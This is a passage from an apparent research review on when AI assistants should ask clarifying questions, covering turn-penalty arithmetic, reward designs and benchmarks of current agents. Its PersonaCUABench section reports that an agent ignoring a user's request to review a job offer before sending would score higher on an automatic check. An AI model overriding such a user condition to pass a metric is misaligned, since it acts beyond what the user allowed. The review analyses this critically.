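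A cost can also remove questions that aren't worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method, REVOIR, on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With no example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences, nearly the same share as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. The cost per question was tiny, so most of the reduction probably came from skipping questions whose answers would have changed nothing.

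People may decide whether to ask a question in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action could turn out much worse than the one they would choose if fully informed.

Assistants can sometimes look for the answer elsewhere instead of asking. If the airline's records show which flight the traveler must mean, p rises to nearly 1 and asking adds little. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks that share one person's attention. Searching on one task leaves that person free to help with the others, so the cost of a question includes the delay in helping with those tasks.

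Developers can derive these costs from evidence. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, did so for a spoken dialogue system, using a task analysis and recorded conversations. The costs covered both the efficiency of the dialogue and the consequences of failure, which a flat penalty per turn leaves out.

### When only turns count

If a team looks only at the number of exchanges, R and L disappear, and a mistake matters only if it makes the conversation longer.

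A wrong guess takes k extra exchanges to repair. The user raises a share d of the wrong guesses within the session that the team counts. The assistant guesses wrong with probability 1 − p, so guessing adds (1 − p)·d·k exchanges on average. A question that settles the matter adds one. Asking therefore takes fewer exchanges only when

(1 − p)·d·k > 1

With k = 4, guessing adds the following number of exchanges on average:

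| Share of errors raised in the session (d) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Half | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A third | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.13 |

Suppose the assistant guesses correctly 70% of the time (p = 0.7), a question adds one exchange, and each wrong guess that is caught adds four. If every wrong guess is caught, guessing adds 1.2 exchanges on average, so asking gives the lower turn count. If only a third are caught, guessing adds 0.4 and gives the lower count. The two are equal when the share caught is 1 ÷ (0.3 × 4), or about 83%. So even a team that catches four out of five wrong guesses would get a lower turn count from an assistant that never asks.

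The metric therefore favors guessing when a team leaves most errors uncounted. A team that traces every repair back to the guess that caused it may instead find that asking more questions reduces the number of turns.

Counting every error doesn't remove the problem. With k = 4, guessing still takes fewer exchanges whenever p is above 0.75. An assistant with an 80% chance of picking the right flight would guess regardless of whether the fee for a wrong change was nothing or $500.

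The calculation assumes that one question resolves the ambiguity completely and that the user answers it. It also assumes that every repair takes the same number of exchanges, that the conversations are otherwise equally long, and that users who raise an error stay until it is fixed. If some users leave when the assistant asks a question, their conversations end early, which makes asking look better on turns than it should but worse on completion.

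The value of k matters as much as d. If the traveler can write "the other one" and the assistant can undo the change for free, a repair takes one exchange. Guessing then never takes more exchanges than asking, even if every error surfaces, and is often better service too.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this kind of case with ambiguous factual questions. In one version, the assistant's answer ended the conversation, and in the other, a simulated user corrected any answer that missed the intended meaning. REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were available, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods needed more questions and more corrections. REVOIR also weighed the quality of the answer, not just the number of messages. However, the simulated user reliably objected to bad answers, which real users often don't do.

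### How often users report a mistake

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, give a rough estimate of d. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the user did, and the other 9% were mixed. One common type, which they call the silent mismatch, closely resembles a wrong guess. The assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, but the answer is plausible enough that the user doesn't remark on it.

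If d is 0.21, counting the mixed cases as raised, and a repair takes four exchanges, then d·k is 0.84. Because this is below 1, guessing takes fewer exchanges than asking, no matter how likely the guess is to be wrong. In conversations with more than one user message, only half the failures were invisible, so d would be about 0.5, and guessing would take fewer exchanges whenever it was right more than half the time.

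These figures are only a loose guide to a service such as flight booking. They cover all kinds of failure, including factual errors that users had no way to recognize, whereas a traveler who gets a confirmation with the wrong date has a good chance of noticing. The higher estimate is also biased upward because it includes only users who wrote back. In addition, the conversations come from old models. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the opening messages again, failures were much rarer. Most of the remaining failures were still classed as invisible, but no user saw the new answers, so that classification is a prediction of how people would react.

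### Turn penalties in dialogue research

Researchers who trained dialogue systems by reinforcement learning commonly penalized every turn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual reward as a success bonus combined with a turn penalty, and states the underlying assumption that shorter dialogues are better. The system in *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback* (Liu, Tür and colleagues, 2018) received a positive reward for completing a task, zero for failing, and a penalty at each turn to make it finish in fewer steps.

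*A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) gives the numbers for a benchmark meant to compare such systems:

Reward = 20 × success − T

Success is 1 or 0, and T is the length of the dialogue in turns, up to a maximum of 25. In the terms used above, R is 20 and L is 0. If a question adds one turn to T, it is worth asking when it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. If it adds two, because the count includes the user's answer, the threshold is 10 points.

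This penalty is mild. The traveler's question raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, so asking it would add 5 points of reward on average, and the penalty would subtract only 1 or 2. A system trained this way would learn to ask the question if training works well and the reward reflects what actually happened.

In a simulation, the second condition is easy to meet, because the program playing the user has a defined goal and can check the result against it. A company with real customers may record many wrong completions as successes. If it detects only a share d of the failures, the rule becomes

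d·(q − p)(R + L) > c

The traveler's question is then worth 5d. Asking is worthwhile only if the company detects more than 20% of its failures when the cost is 1, or more than 40% when the cost is 2. So a penalty that is harmless in a simulator can suppress the same question in a product, even at the same size.

Setting L to zero also gives a wrong booking the same score as no booking, if the two conversations are equally long. A failure scores −2 after two turns and −25 after 25 turns, so a system that expects to fail anyway does best by ending the conversation early.

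A system can still ask plenty of questions under a turn penalty. *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search* (Eberhart and McMillan, 2021) describes a system that helps programmers find a function in a software library. It could suggest keywords, recommend a single function, show a list or ask the programmer to reword the search. The reward subtracted 1 point per turn and more for long lists, and during training it added 10 points for success. Across 1,000 simulated conversations for each library, the learned policy and a handwritten one both earned significantly more reward than a baseline that only listed search results. A test with four human programmers found advantages and disadvantages to both the learned policy and the baseline.

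The learned policy did ask less than the handwritten one would have. In one of the two libraries, it asked for a new query or suggested keywords 190 times, while the handwritten rules would have done so 443 times in the same situations. Mostly it recommended a function instead. Eberhart and McMillan had tuned both policies to a reward with the same turn penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference. But a wrong recommendation here wasted little more than a turn, and guessing first makes sense when a wrong guess does so little harm.

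### What NJFun learned about confirming

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone system for finding things to do in New Jersey. It is a useful contrast because its reward had no turn penalty. The system needed an activity, a place and a time of day, and its speech recognition was unreliable. After hearing "Lambertville", it could confirm ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or move on. It also had to choose between open questions and more restrictive ones. In total, it had two options in each of 42 situations, which makes about 4.4 trillion possible policies.

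Fifty-four AT&T employees first called a version that chose at random between the two options, producing 311 conversations. A conversation earned +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the assigned activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. The researchers used these data to estimate how callers respond to each option, then computed the policy with the highest expected reward.

Under the resulting policy, the system confirmed mainly when speech recognition confidence was low. The confidence level at which it stopped confirming differed between the activity, the place and the time, and depended on how well the call had gone so far. This matches the inequality, since a confirmation helps most when the system's guess is least reliable.

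The reason the policy ever skipped a confirmation is less obvious. With c = 0, asking is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of success at all. An unneeded confirmation may have given the system another chance to mishear the caller, or there may have been too little data to show a small benefit. Either way, the policy skipped some confirmations even though it had no incentive to save turns, so a reward based on success alone doesn't necessarily produce endless questions.

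Another 21 employees then tested the learned policy in 124 conversations. Completion rose from 52% to 64%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), while a measure that gave partial credit improved significantly. Callers' ratings did not change significantly. The researchers also estimated how some fixed policies would have done from the few training calls that happened to follow them. The fixed policy that came closest to the learned one used open questions and always confirmed. The same policy without confirmations did much worse, though these comparisons rest on only 11 to 15 calls each.

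### An early test of question costs

*Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) directly varied the penalty for asking a question, so it is the closest past experiment to the one needed to test the turn-penalty argument. A simulated teacher asked a bot questions about movies, and the bot looked for the answer in a list of facts. The bot could ask the teacher one question before answering.

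The researchers reported results for two tasks. In one, the teacher's question contained misspellings that the bot had never seen, such as "Which movvie did Tom Hanks sttar in?" The bot could ask whether the teacher meant a correctly spelled version. In the other, the facts containing the answer were missing. The bot could say that it didn't know and ask for the answer, which it then had to remember until the teacher repeated the question.

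The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the bot had asked:

| Final answer | Bot asked a question | Bot did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 − c | 1 |
| Wrong | −1 − c | −1 |

The cost c ranged from 0 to 2. Since R and L are both 1 here, asking is worthwhile when 2(q − p) > c. At a cost of 2, asking is never worthwhile, even if it turns certain failure into certain success.

Li and colleagues trained three kinds of student bot. The good student always had the relevant facts and a correctly spelled question. The poor student always had the problem that the task was designed around, and the medium student had it half the time. One small neural network decided whether to ask, and others chose the answer. The researchers trained the answering networks first and then all the networks together, so the bot could answer somewhat competently before it learned when to ask.

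The poor student always asked when the penalty for asking was low and asked less often as it rose. The good student didn't need to ask about spelling. On the missing-answer task, it asked when the penalty was low but stopped at a lower penalty than the medium and poor students did. As questions became rarer, the accuracy of the poor and medium students fell, while the good student's held up better.

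Separate experiments, using a related network and no penalty for asking, indicate how much asking helped. On misspelled questions, accuracy was 74% for a bot trained and tested without asking and 81% for one trained and tested with it. When the answer was missing, accuracy was below 1% without asking and 89% with it. Under the inequality, these figures mean that asking would stop being worthwhile above a penalty of about 0.13 for misspellings and about 1.75 for missing answers. The experiment that penalized questions used different networks, so these are not its actual switching points, but they illustrate how one fixed penalty can stop a bot from asking moderately useful questions while it still asks vital ones.

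The simulator caught every wrong answer and deducted a point for each, but a high enough penalty per turn still made it better for the bot to answer without asking. Accuracy fell for that reason, not because training failed. So uncounted errors are not the only reason a bot may ask too few questions.

The evidence has limits. The bot could ask only once, and the task fixed the kind of question. The researchers repeated each training run five times and kept the best model, so the results don't show how reliably a bot learns this pattern. They also collected about 10,000 training conversations with human teachers for each of two tasks, and asking improved accuracy there too, but they varied the cost of a question only with the simulated teacher.

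A small memory network can show that the incentive works as the inequality predicts in a system that learns when to ask almost entirely from its reward, but not how strong the effect would be in a current language model. A current model starts reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training and may keep asking after the reward has stopped favoring it. It can also look up the missing fact or state an assumption, so it could ask less without becoming less accurate. But it may also carry a habit from one task to another. A model penalized for questions about draft emails might stop asking which flight to change, and a bot that only answers movie questions can't show whether that happens. Experiments that train language models with a penalty for questions come closer to settling this.

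## How training rewards change the number and quality of questions

Two features of training can discourage a language model from asking questions. If raters compare single replies, a complete guess may look better than a question, because a question helps only once the user has answered it. The reward may also penalize questions directly, as it did for the movie bot in the 2016 experiment. Researchers have since studied both problems in language models, and some have tried rewarding a question for what the user's answer makes possible.

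### Judging one reply at a time

In ordinary preference training, raters never see how the assistant would have used the user's answer to a clarifying question. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters therefore prefer complete but presumptuous responses, and that this is why language models so often guess instead of asking.

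One proposal is to have raters judge a reply after the next turn. If the assistant asks a question, each rater answers it, reads the assistant's next reply, and decides whether it met their need. Several raters with different intentions do this for the same request, and the reply that satisfies the most raters wins. In the flight example, guessing satisfies 70 travelers in 100 and asking satisfies 95, so the question wins. In a tie the direct answer wins, which has the same effect as a tiny penalty for asking.

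Zhang and colleagues used simulated raters in the experiment. They took questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by several human annotators, and treated each distinct answer as the one a different user wanted. A language model played each user, who counted as satisfied if the assistant's final answer matched the annotator's.

The main comparison used three small models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma) that always asked a question before answering. One version of each learned which questions to ask from an existing reward model, built from 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Another version learned from the simulated users' outcomes. The versions trained on outcomes scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher on F1, used here as a 0-to-100 measure of how well the final answers matched the ones users expected.

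Single-reply preferences can favor worse questions. Every model in the comparison asked a question every time, so the results don't show that these preferences lead to fewer questions. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the outcome-based versions learned from correct answers to the same kind of question, while the existing reward model had learned from chatbot replies in general.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could choose between asking and answering. Before preference training, Llama 2 asked about 12% of the time, Llama 3 40% and Gemma 43%. Training on replies judged later, by their simulated outcomes, raised those rates to 56%, 57% and 61% and increased F1 by 0.9 to 4.3 points. But the researchers didn't train a matching version on preferences between single replies, so the experiment doesn't establish that such preferences suppress questions.

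It is also unclear how many of the added questions were necessary. Llama 2's choices about when to ask matched human judgments of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% from choosing at random. Even on unambiguous requests, the models that always asked beat the ones that always answered. The simulated user had access to the expected answer, so its replies may have contained hints, although the researchers discarded any reply that stated the answer.

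### What preference training removed

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) looked for a drop in question-asking in models that had already gone through preference training. It counted three types of grounding acts, the things people say to check or show that they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see".

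One study used 300 conversations in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation to charity. GPT-3.5 generated a replacement for each of that person's messages, given the same conversation up to that point. Its replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act, such as a clarifying question. In the support and charity conversations, none of its replies contained a clarifying question.

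To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues compared open models before and after preference training, and concluded that this training erodes grounding. They used two training methods. DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and PPO is a form of reinforcement learning. These are the shares of messages in the emotional support conversations that contained each act:

| Who wrote the messages | Follow-up questions | Clarifying questions | Acknowledgments |
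|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 3.1% | 12.9% |
| Mistral 7B before preference training | 20.0% | 0.5% | 12.1% |
| Mistral 7B after DPO | 16.0% | 0.9% | 19.1% |
| Llama 7B before preference training | 15.2% | 2.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama 7B after DPO | 11.2% | 2.1% | 16.1% |
| Llama 7B after PPO | 12.1% | 2.6% | 14.1% |

Follow-up questions fell in all three comparisons, but clarifying questions fell in only one, and only slightly. Clarifying questions were so rare that chance could explain the changes. Mistral's increase was roughly five messages out of about 1,100.

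Agreement with the human supporters about when to use each act fell more consistently. For clarifying questions, Llama's chance-corrected agreement dropped from 14 to between 5 and 7, on a scale where 100 is perfect. So after preference training, Llama asked clarifying questions about as often as before, but less often where a person had asked one.

The fall in follow-up questions may still matter. Shaikh and colleagues count a question as clarifying only if it checks what the other person meant, so "Are you happy about the new position?" counts as a follow-up. But a supporter may need the answer before giving useful advice, and some of the lost follow-ups were probably like this.

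The preference data also fit the argument about single replies. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. These figures count every question, even polite ones that seek no information.

When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, follow-ups rose from 10.8% of its messages to 42.3%, well above the human rate, but its agreement with the human supporters on when to ask remained poor. The models tested are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

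### Charging by user effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tested PPP (productivity, proactivity and personalization), a training method whose reward penalizes questions according to how much work they make for the user. A language model rewrote precise requests as vague ones, and only the simulated user could see the precise version. In one set of tasks, the agent had to find the functions in a software project that needed changing. In another, it had to answer difficult research questions by searching a collection of documents.

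The simulated user sorts each question into one of three categories:

| Effort | What the question asks of the user | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The precise request already contains the answer | +0.05 for the session if all questions are low-effort |
| Medium | The user thinks about it but can't answer | −0.1 per question |
| High | The user has to do extra work, such as reading documentation or code | −0.5 per question |

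The agent also earns a reward for the task itself and another for respecting the user's preferences. For example, some simulated users dislike questions, and the agent loses a full point for asking them anything. Otherwise, the agent loses no points for an easy question, whereas under a turn penalty it would.

Sun and colleagues also classify a session as high-effort if the agent answers a vague request wrongly without asking anything, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. This fixes a basic flaw in turn counts. However, the reward's penalties apply to questions, so the rule seems to affect only the proactivity score, which measures the share of low-effort sessions during evaluation.

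Training also keeps the total reward between 0 and 1, so a failed task earns 0 no matter how many bad questions the agent asked. The penalties therefore matter only when the agent at least partly succeeds. If success is all or nothing, a high-effort question halves the reward for succeeding, so it is worth asking only if it more than doubles the chance of success. A medium-effort question is worth asking if it raises that chance from 45% to just over 50%.

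In preliminary runs without any penalty or bonus, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and 51% of them were good. With the penalty, it asked 0.81 per session, and 90% were good. With both the penalty and the bonus, it asked 1.10 per session, and 93% were good.

These percentages don't reflect the drop in the number of good questions per session, which fell from 2.39 to 0.72 with the penalty and recovered only to 1.02 with the bonus. The penalty removed about 96% of the bad questions but also 70% of the good ones. Sun and colleagues give no success rates for these runs, so it's unclear whether the agent needed the questions it stopped asking. "Good" probably means easy for the user to answer, and an agent can ask several easy questions when one would do.

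The main experiment gives indirect evidence. It compares the full reward with versions that leave parts of it out:

| Training | Software: task score | Software: proactivity | Research: task score | Research: proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 18.20 | 37.60 |
| Task success only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 25.45 | 39.60 |
| Full reward without the effort terms | 53.35 | 37.75 | 23.00 | 44.79 |
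| Full reward | 56.26 | 75.55 | 26.63 | 47.69 |

Training with the full reward produced about the same task scores as training on success alone, which suggests that the effort terms did not remove many necessary questions.

Training on success alone also changed proactivity very little, lowering it by 1.25 points on the software tasks and raising it by 2.00 on the research tasks. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' conclusion that purely task-oriented training harms interaction. The personalization score supports that conclusion better, since it fell by 11.64 and 16.55 points respectively.

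Training with the full reward made the agent ask more than the original model did. The share of sessions with at least one question rose from 50% to 100% on vague software requests and from 51% to 85% on vague research requests. The agent still seldom asked about precise requests. A model trained with a penalty can therefore ask fewer questions than one trained without it, but still more than the original model.

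Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on real software problems. The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the baselines, and participants considered the number about right 79% of the time. They often complained that GPT-5 and the original model asked too few. They rated the PPP agent 3.75 overall, the original model 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79. But the PPP agent asked more high-effort questions than the others, and some participants found its questions excessive or generic. The simulated user had evidently underestimated how much work some questions would be for a person.

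A fixed penalty for asking questions also doesn't vary with the stakes of each task. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant to follow numerical penalties given as input. A developer could then lower the penalty for questions where mistakes are serious, without training a separate model.

### Crediting a question for what it achieves

*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea of judging a reply by what follows. A simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation several times from each candidate reply. The reply's reward is then

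MR = average of R*(t | g) over the simulated conversations

where t is a whole conversation, g is the user's goal and R* scores how well the conversation went. A clarifying question can earn a high reward if it tends to lead to good conversations.

*Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* explains that R* combines the result of the task with two measures of the user's experience. One penalizes length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a message with ten questions gets a larger penalty than a message with one. The other rewards interactive behavior, including asking questions, so the model gets some credit for asking even if the answer doesn't help.

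In a trial, 201 people wrote documents with the help of an AI assistant. Those who used CollabLLM reported better documents and greater efficiency than those who used the Llama 3.1 model it was trained from. Instructing the original model to ask questions didn't work as well, because users found the questions repetitive. The participants judged their own documents, so the trial is better evidence of user approval than of task success.

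*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for the questions it asks. Part of the reward is for putting its reasoning and question in the required format, and the rest depends on whether a language model judges the question relevant, clear, specific and useful for the task. Neither part depends on whether the task succeeds. Yet on simulated bookings for hotels, restaurants and trains, task success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation length fell from 8.12 turns to 5.82.

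A well-timed question probably prevented failed attempts and later corrections. But Acikgoz and colleagues don't report how many questions the model asked, and nothing in the reward discourages needless ones. They built the training conversations around ambiguities that required a question and based the test on the same collection of dialogues. The result may therefore not carry over to users whose requests are mostly clear.

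Even when questions are free and every mistake counts, a model may not learn to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small model to answer questions about financial reports. One question was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", for a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, starts with a reward for the accuracy of the final answer and adds two terms. The first is the information gain from each question:

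Gain = log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A copy of the model that doesn't change during training estimates these probabilities. If the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and multiplying that by a weight of 0.3 gives 0.42 points. In the carryforward example, a model without this training asked for "more context", and the user only restated the request, which gains almost nothing. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and then found the right figure.

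The other term depends on whether annotators had labeled the request ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets nothing for answering one directly. Li and colleagues trained the model with and without each term:

| Reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) |
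|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and ambiguity term | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

When training rewarded only the final answer, the model asked clarifying questions on fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests, even though asking carried no penalty. This is probably because it never asked before reinforcement learning began. The training method samples five attempts at each request and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If a model asks in one attempt out of 50, about 90% of these groups contain no question, so training can't reinforce asking in them. A model may therefore rarely ask even if its training didn't penalize extra turns.

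The full reward improved accuracy but also produced many needless questions. About 84% of the requests in the dataset are clear. If the test set has the same mix, then out of every 100 requests, the model asks questions on roughly 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. The reward's ambiguity term helps explain this, because on its own it makes asking worthwhile whenever a request has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous. The model asked less often on two sets of general knowledge questions that it hadn't trained on, at 5.6% and 9.4% of the time.

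### Fewer questions and more success

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of questions and raised task success in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small "clarifier" model to work alongside an agent that handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. After the agent takes an action, the clarifier can ask the user a question or stay silent. Its reward is the change in the log probability it assigns to the user's true goal, averaged over the words of the goal.

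This reward has no separate penalty for asking a question. Staying silent earns 0, and a question earns less than 0 if the exchange makes the true goal seem less likely, for instance by introducing irrelevant details. The researchers also made the simulated user give information only in response to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise, the clarifier could have earned rewards by asking vague questions.

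They compared this reward with two alternatives:

| Clarifier | Questions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.4% |
| Untrained | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 2.9 | 13.2% |
| Trained on the probability of the goal after the answer, ignoring the probability before | 2.4 | 12.8% |
| Trained on information gain | 1.3 | 17.8% |

All three kinds of training reduced the number of questions, but only training on information gain raised the success rate. The agent got worse under the other two, but a team that looked only at question counts would have seen progress in all three.

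The differences are small, and the test had only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. But the same clarifier also helped when Deng and colleagues paired it with other agents. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with it, and the average task took only 0.3 more steps.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete software bug reports before an agent tries to fix the bugs. Its reward has four equal parts. Questions should not ask for information already in the report, should not be generic or repetitive, should be ones the user can answer, and should seek the kinds of information that most affect the agent's success. The researchers estimated which kinds those were by removing different details from bug reports and recording how often the agent still succeeded. Error messages and similar evidence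 of what went wrong appeared to matter most.

The agent fixed 36.8% of 250 bugs with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, compared with 22.4% when it asked nothing and 41.6% when it had the full report. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions on average and GPT-5 asked 5.1, so CLARITI achieved about the same success with 41% fewer questions. All the questions come in a single round before the agent starts work, so asking fewer saves the user effort but doesn't reduce the number of turns.

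However, reinforcement learning doubled the number of questions CLARITI asked and raised the agent's success rate by 12.6 percentage points. Before that stage, when CLARITI had learned only from examples, it asked 1.5 questions and the agent fixed 24.2% of the bugs. The method therefore appears to cut questions only when CLARITI is compared with GPT-5 rather than with its own earlier version.

The number of questions was again a poor predictor of success when parts of the reward were left out. Without the reward for answerable questions, the model asked 2.5 questions and its success rate was only 24.4%. Without the reward for important information, it asked 2.2 and its success rate was 32.0%.

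Information gain, CIGAsk and CLARITI all depend on knowing what the user wanted. Deng and colleagues used the true goal, Li and colleagues the correct answer and a label for ambiguity, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues the complete bug report. A company that trains on real conversations, as Cursor does with Composer, usually has none of these. It can see how many turns a conversation took and how the user reacted, but it often can't tell whether a question was necessary.

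## How often current assistants and agents ask before acting

The models in those training experiments were mostly small, but many leading models also rarely ask users questions, at least when looking up information on the web. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as agents that operate a web browser. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked the user a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. None of the other seven did so in more than 5%.

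Many requests need no question, so a low rate of asking is not in itself a fault. The benchmark is useful here because it also records what each user left out and what each question was about.

### What browser agents ask about

The 74 tasks come from existing benchmarks. In 38, the agent gathers information from live websites, and in the other 36 it takes an action, such as sending an email or booking a stay, on copies of real sites. A language model played 44 users who differed in age, expertise, income and time pressure. It read the original instruction and a user's profile, then phrased the request as that user would. The agent saw only this request and could ask up to five questions. For comparison, each agent also attempted every task with the original instruction.

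On average, the agents met 69% of a task's requirements when they had the original instruction and 44% when a simulated user had reworded it. These are the shares of reworded requests on which each agent asked at least one question:

| Agent | Information tasks | Action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% |
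| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Agents asked more often on action tasks largely because some users wanted to review something first. They asked in 78% of those runs, but in only 16% of the runs where the user just wanted the job done. Users left out far more detail on information tasks, but agents rarely asked.

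The questions also often failed to address what the user had left out. Of the 609 questions, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the 53% were probably confirmations that users had requested. The shares are approximate because a language model sorted the questions, and human annotators agreed with it only modestly, after correcting for chance, on what a user had already said.

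To test whether more questions would help, Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra again and required it to ask at least one question before acting. It asked 2.4 questions per run and took 9.5 more steps, but its average score on reworded requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On information tasks, it learned no more about what the users wanted. On action tasks with the original, complete instruction, its score fell from 0.583 to 0.472.

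The simulated user's answers explain part of this result. In the main experiment, 78% of them added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case the agent sensibly asked which year a trip was for. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The result also comes from forcing the agent to ask, so it doesn't show that well-chosen questions are useless.

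Even perfect questions would not have prevented most of the lower scores. Among runs that scored lower than with the original instruction, 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had said but got some of it wrong.

Another 11.2% of these lower-scoring runs stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review. One user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. MiniMax M3 prepared the offer and stopped, and the user rated it 5 out of 5, but the automatic check recorded a failure because no offer had gone out. An agent that ignored the user's condition and sent the offer could have passed. A team that tuned its agent to this completion score would reward over-compliance, even without counting turns.

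### Too few questions and too many

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that some models ask too few clarifying questions and others keep asking for too long. It paired each of 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report", with a clarifying question and six kinds of simulated user. One kind answers precisely, another refuses to clarify, and the rest are vague, off topic, contradictory or factually wrong. At each point in the resulting 6,120 short conversations, the model under test had to choose between asking and answering.

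The benchmark treats a question as the right response to the opening request and to an unhelpful reply. After a precise reply or a refusal, the model should go ahead and answer. Here is how often four of the ten models chose correctly:

| Model | Opening request (should ask) | Vague reply (should ask) | Precise reply (should answer) | Refusal to clarify (should answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 95.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
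| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1% | 94.8% | 36.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.4% | 36.5% | 96.6% | 72.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a quarter of the ambiguous requests immediately, but asked another question after 63% of precise replies. Qwen usually asked one question and then answered, regardless of what the user replied. A developer who wanted fewer turns could remove many of Claude's extra questions without harm, but pushing Qwen toward fewer turns would make it worse. However, the benchmark sets the correct choice by type of user, so some of the precise replies may have left something else unclear. Giving the model an explicit choice between asking and answering probably also makes it ask more than it would in ordinary use.

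Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, and increasingly so as a conversation goes on, but the evidence for the increase is weak. Their accuracy figures for the second decision appear to count a conversation as correct only if the first decision was also right. Gemini's accuracy was 89.4% on the first decision and 72.4% on the second alone. Multiplying these gives 64.7%, close to the reported 64.4%. The same calculation matches the reported figures for the other nine models to within about a point. A score like this can fall with each added decision even if the model chooses equally well each time.

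An agent on a phone may be able to learn what the user wants without asking. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated Android phone and a log of its owner's past actions. The owner's profile, with preferences such as diet and budget, is given only to a language model that plays the owner and answers the agent's questions. The benchmark has 42 fully specified tasks, 86 that depend on preferences ("order lunch for me today"), and 64 in which the agent gets no instruction and must decide whether to act, ask or do nothing.

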